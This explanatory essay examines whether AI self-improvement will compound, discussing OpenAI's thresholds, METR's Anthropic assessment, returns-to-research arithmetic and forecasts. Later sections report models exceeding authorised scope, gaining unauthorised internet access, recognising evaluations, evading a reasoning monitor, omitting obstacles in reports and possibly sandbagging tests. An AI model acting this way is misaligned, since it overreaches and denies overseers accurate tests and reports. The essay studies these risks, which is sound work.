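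The 2025 framework sets the "High" threshold for self-improvement at roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means full automation of AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Even if METR is right about Anthropic, a doubled pace is well below the fivefold speedup that would be a sign of "Critical".

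In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model, did not reach the level. The system card, which thezvi quotes, describes five tests:

- finding out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
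- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set prediction accuracy (the NanoGPT test)
- improving an existing model on one task within a fixed budget of time and compute
- training a model on data from a competition, with a score on held-out examples

The NanoGPT test comes closest to measuring whether a system can improve the process that makes its successors. If the original training program needs 60 minutes to reach the required accuracy and the revised one needs 20, the same computers can train three such models in the time one used to take. The accuracy target keeps the system from saving time by training a worse model. But a change that speeds up training for a small model may not help with a very large one, and testing it at full size costs as much as training a new flagship model.

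GPT-6.2 Astra's result on this test was "a huge jump", according to thezvi, who still doubts that the five tests give a full picture without experience from internal use. Some of the scores went down. Astra and Sol were very close on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, but OpenAI put only one of them over the threshold. So two systems can rank close together overall and still differ in the skill that matters most to the loop.

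### When gains compound

The process is self-sustaining only if the improvements from one round of research produce at least as large an improvement in the next, which a faster pace doesn't establish.

Economists and AI forecasters express this with a number, often called r, for the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Software quality has doubled when the software gets the same results from half the computing power, so a company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality therefore doubles the research effort for the next round.

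The table follows a single doubling of research effort through three rounds with no further help from outside.

| Round | Doublings if r = 0.7 | Improvement | Doublings if r = 1.3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.6 times | 1.30 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.4 times | 1.69 | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.3 times | 2.20 | 4.6 times |
| Total | 1.53 | 2.9 times | 5.19 | 36 times |

With r = 0.7, each round yields 70% of the doublings of the round before, so the total can never exceed 2.33 doublings, or about five times the starting quality. With r = 1, each round yields one doubling, and with r = 1.3, each round yields more than the last. As with Chalmers's shrinking gains, a comparator can't distinguish these cases, because it ranks each successor above its parent in all of them.

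One way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. If quality doubled every 10 months while effort doubled every 12, r would be 12/10, or 1.2. Both rates are hard to measure, and a small error in either can move the estimate across 1. METR's figure of 1.9 isn't a measure of r, because an AI assistant can double the pace of research once even if new ideas then become much harder to find.

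Estimates of r fall on both sides of the line. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The range for r includes both columns of the table, so these probabilities rest largely on judgment.

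### Computing power and training time

The table is based on the assumption that faster research requires only more AI researchers. But they also need computers to test their ideas, and better software doesn't build new data centres. Suppose that doubling software quality adds only 0.6 of a doubling to effective research effort, because the researchers have to wait for computers or because people still do some of the work. An r of 1.3 then gives only 0.78 doublings per round (1.3 × 0.6), and the gains shrink toward zero.

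Whether this happens depends on how well additional thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on four AI companies. In the first, researchers and compute could largely replace each other. In the second, experiments on the best models needed more and more compute, and a shortage of it held research back. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

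Longer training slows the loop but doesn't lower r. If each round takes two months, roughly the interval between Anthropic's unreleased models, the three rounds with r = 1.3 take half a year. If each round takes six months, they take a year and a half, which gives people more time to react.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. A bottleneck could still exist, especially one that would appear only at a higher speed than anyone has reached.

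### What forecasters expect

Most of the forecasts that followed METR's assessment moved towards earlier dates. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data on its own research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. He puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025 that many people then considered extreme. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

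These projections extrapolate from a rise from under 1% to 26% in just six months. The rise may continue, but companies presumably began with the work that was easiest to hand over. The remaining tasks include choosing research questions and judging results that no program can check, where models have made the least measurable progress.

People who accept METR's numbers can still argue that gains will be slow. McCandlish, summarising METR, writes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Real research tasks also look harder than benchmarks, as Naam argued from the companies' own data. And r needn't stay the same. If it falls from 1.3 in the first round to 1.0 in the second and 0.7 in the third, the total improvement is about 11 times, after which the gains shrink. That improvement would be enormous by ordinary standards, but far short of an endless explosion.

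The sceptics' recent record is mixed, though. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central figure is well above his range, but the lower end of its overall judgment, 1.3, matches the top of it.

### More able, with what aims?

A measure of intelligence ranks systems by what they can achieve and doesn't show which goals they will pursue when their instructions leave room for choice. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, the goal comes from the environment, and an agent that is better at reaching any goal is also better at reaching harmful ones.

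OpenAI met the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release it shelved after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. A test of ability alone would not have given OpenAI a reason to stop the release. The same problem appeared on a small scale in RSI Arena, where some agents made their models more competent and therefore more useful for harmful requests.

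So a successor needs to meet at least two conditions before it is accepted, one on ability and one on behaviour. Behaviour is harder to test because serious misbehaviour may be rare and a capable system may act differently when somebody is watching.

### Tests that the system recognises

A behaviour test is informative only if the system acts in the test as it would in real use. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks, but never in those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of test tasks. In 1,000 test tasks it would overstep about once, so the examiners would estimate a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

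OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. thezvi argues that a similar score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model more often recognises that it is being tested.

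Systems may also do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. OpenAI's biological tests showed slight regressions and little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. According to thezvi, the best explanation is that the model recognized it was being tested and held back. The two sets of tasks also differed, which could explain the gap, and the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

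A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, could receive fewer safeguards than its ability calls for, because safeguards are triggered by a rating such as "High" or "Critical" that depends on those tests. This differs from the usual effect of a low score in the loop, which is to favour caution, because nobody promotes a successor that looks weak. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the risks that needed further research.

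### Errors that pass to successors

Unlike a flaw in an ordinary product, a flaw in a system that does AI research can also affect the systems it helps to make. OpenAI describes this risk in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card. A model could produce unsuitable training data, incorrect test results or a misleading account of an experiment, and this work might look ordinary and do no harm at first. If it got through automated checks and human review, it could weaken the research and safety measures that later models depend on.

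If a company uses its present models to check the training data of its next ones, errors that the present models can't detect will tend to stay in the data, even if no model has bad intentions. Zhou's experiments showed that training can make a model's mistakes more convincing, even to judges from other companies.

The problem gets worse as the number of changes grows. Reviewers who catch 95% of faulty changes miss 5 out of 100 and 50 out of 1,000. If AI multiplies the number of changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers also have less time for each change, so the share they catch will probably fall. A company can use AI reviewers to keep up, but then it again has to know how good those reviewers are.

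### Checks that fall behind

A faster loop leaves less time for careful evaluation. METR's assessment lasted 11 weeks, and in that time Anthropic completed one or two further training runs, so part of what METR set out to study changed before the assessment ended. At twice the old pace, AI development advances as far in 11 weeks as it used to in 22.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the same delay. METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it covers. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR made a stronger claim about the present, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appears to have been crossed.

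A warning that takes 16 weeks can still come early if progress is slow. If r is below 1, the models would change less and less between reviews and the evaluators would catch up, but if r is above 1, each review would cover a smaller share of what had happened since the last one. People who expect bounded gains can therefore reasonably worry less about this delay, but they would need to know r to be sure, and the companies hold most of the data needed to estimate it.

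### Proposed responses

One response is to give outsiders more access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, as part of a wider call to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting outside evaluators. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from that commitment and illustrates why evaluators are useful.

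METR's experience partly supports him. Its evaluators found that a public report understated the pace, which nobody outside could have discovered. But their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from what they published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on it. That protects the public from being misled about how much is missing, but it doesn't let anyone check the conclusion. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the full evidence without giving it to competitors.

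Regular reporting is a milder version of the same idea. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety policy. Such reports would help readers judge whether gains compound only if they gave research effort and software progress separately and used the same method each time. A reader can't estimate r from a single speed-up figure or a statement that the company is below some threshold.

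Companies can also slow the loop themselves. OpenAI paused a large training run until it had new safety and security requirements in place, and restarted the run on 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

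These reviews are meant to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling them "an aspirational north star", because each generation's new abilities make it hard to match those industries' rigour. The same guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting a limit beyond which training must stop. That directly addresses the weakness in the behaviour tests, if examiners can tell when a model has recognised one.

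A pause by one company does little to slow the overall pace if its competitors continue. Amodei therefore asked for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. During the same weeks, METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic. An agreement to slow down would need a measure of the pace that all parties accept, but current estimates for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9.
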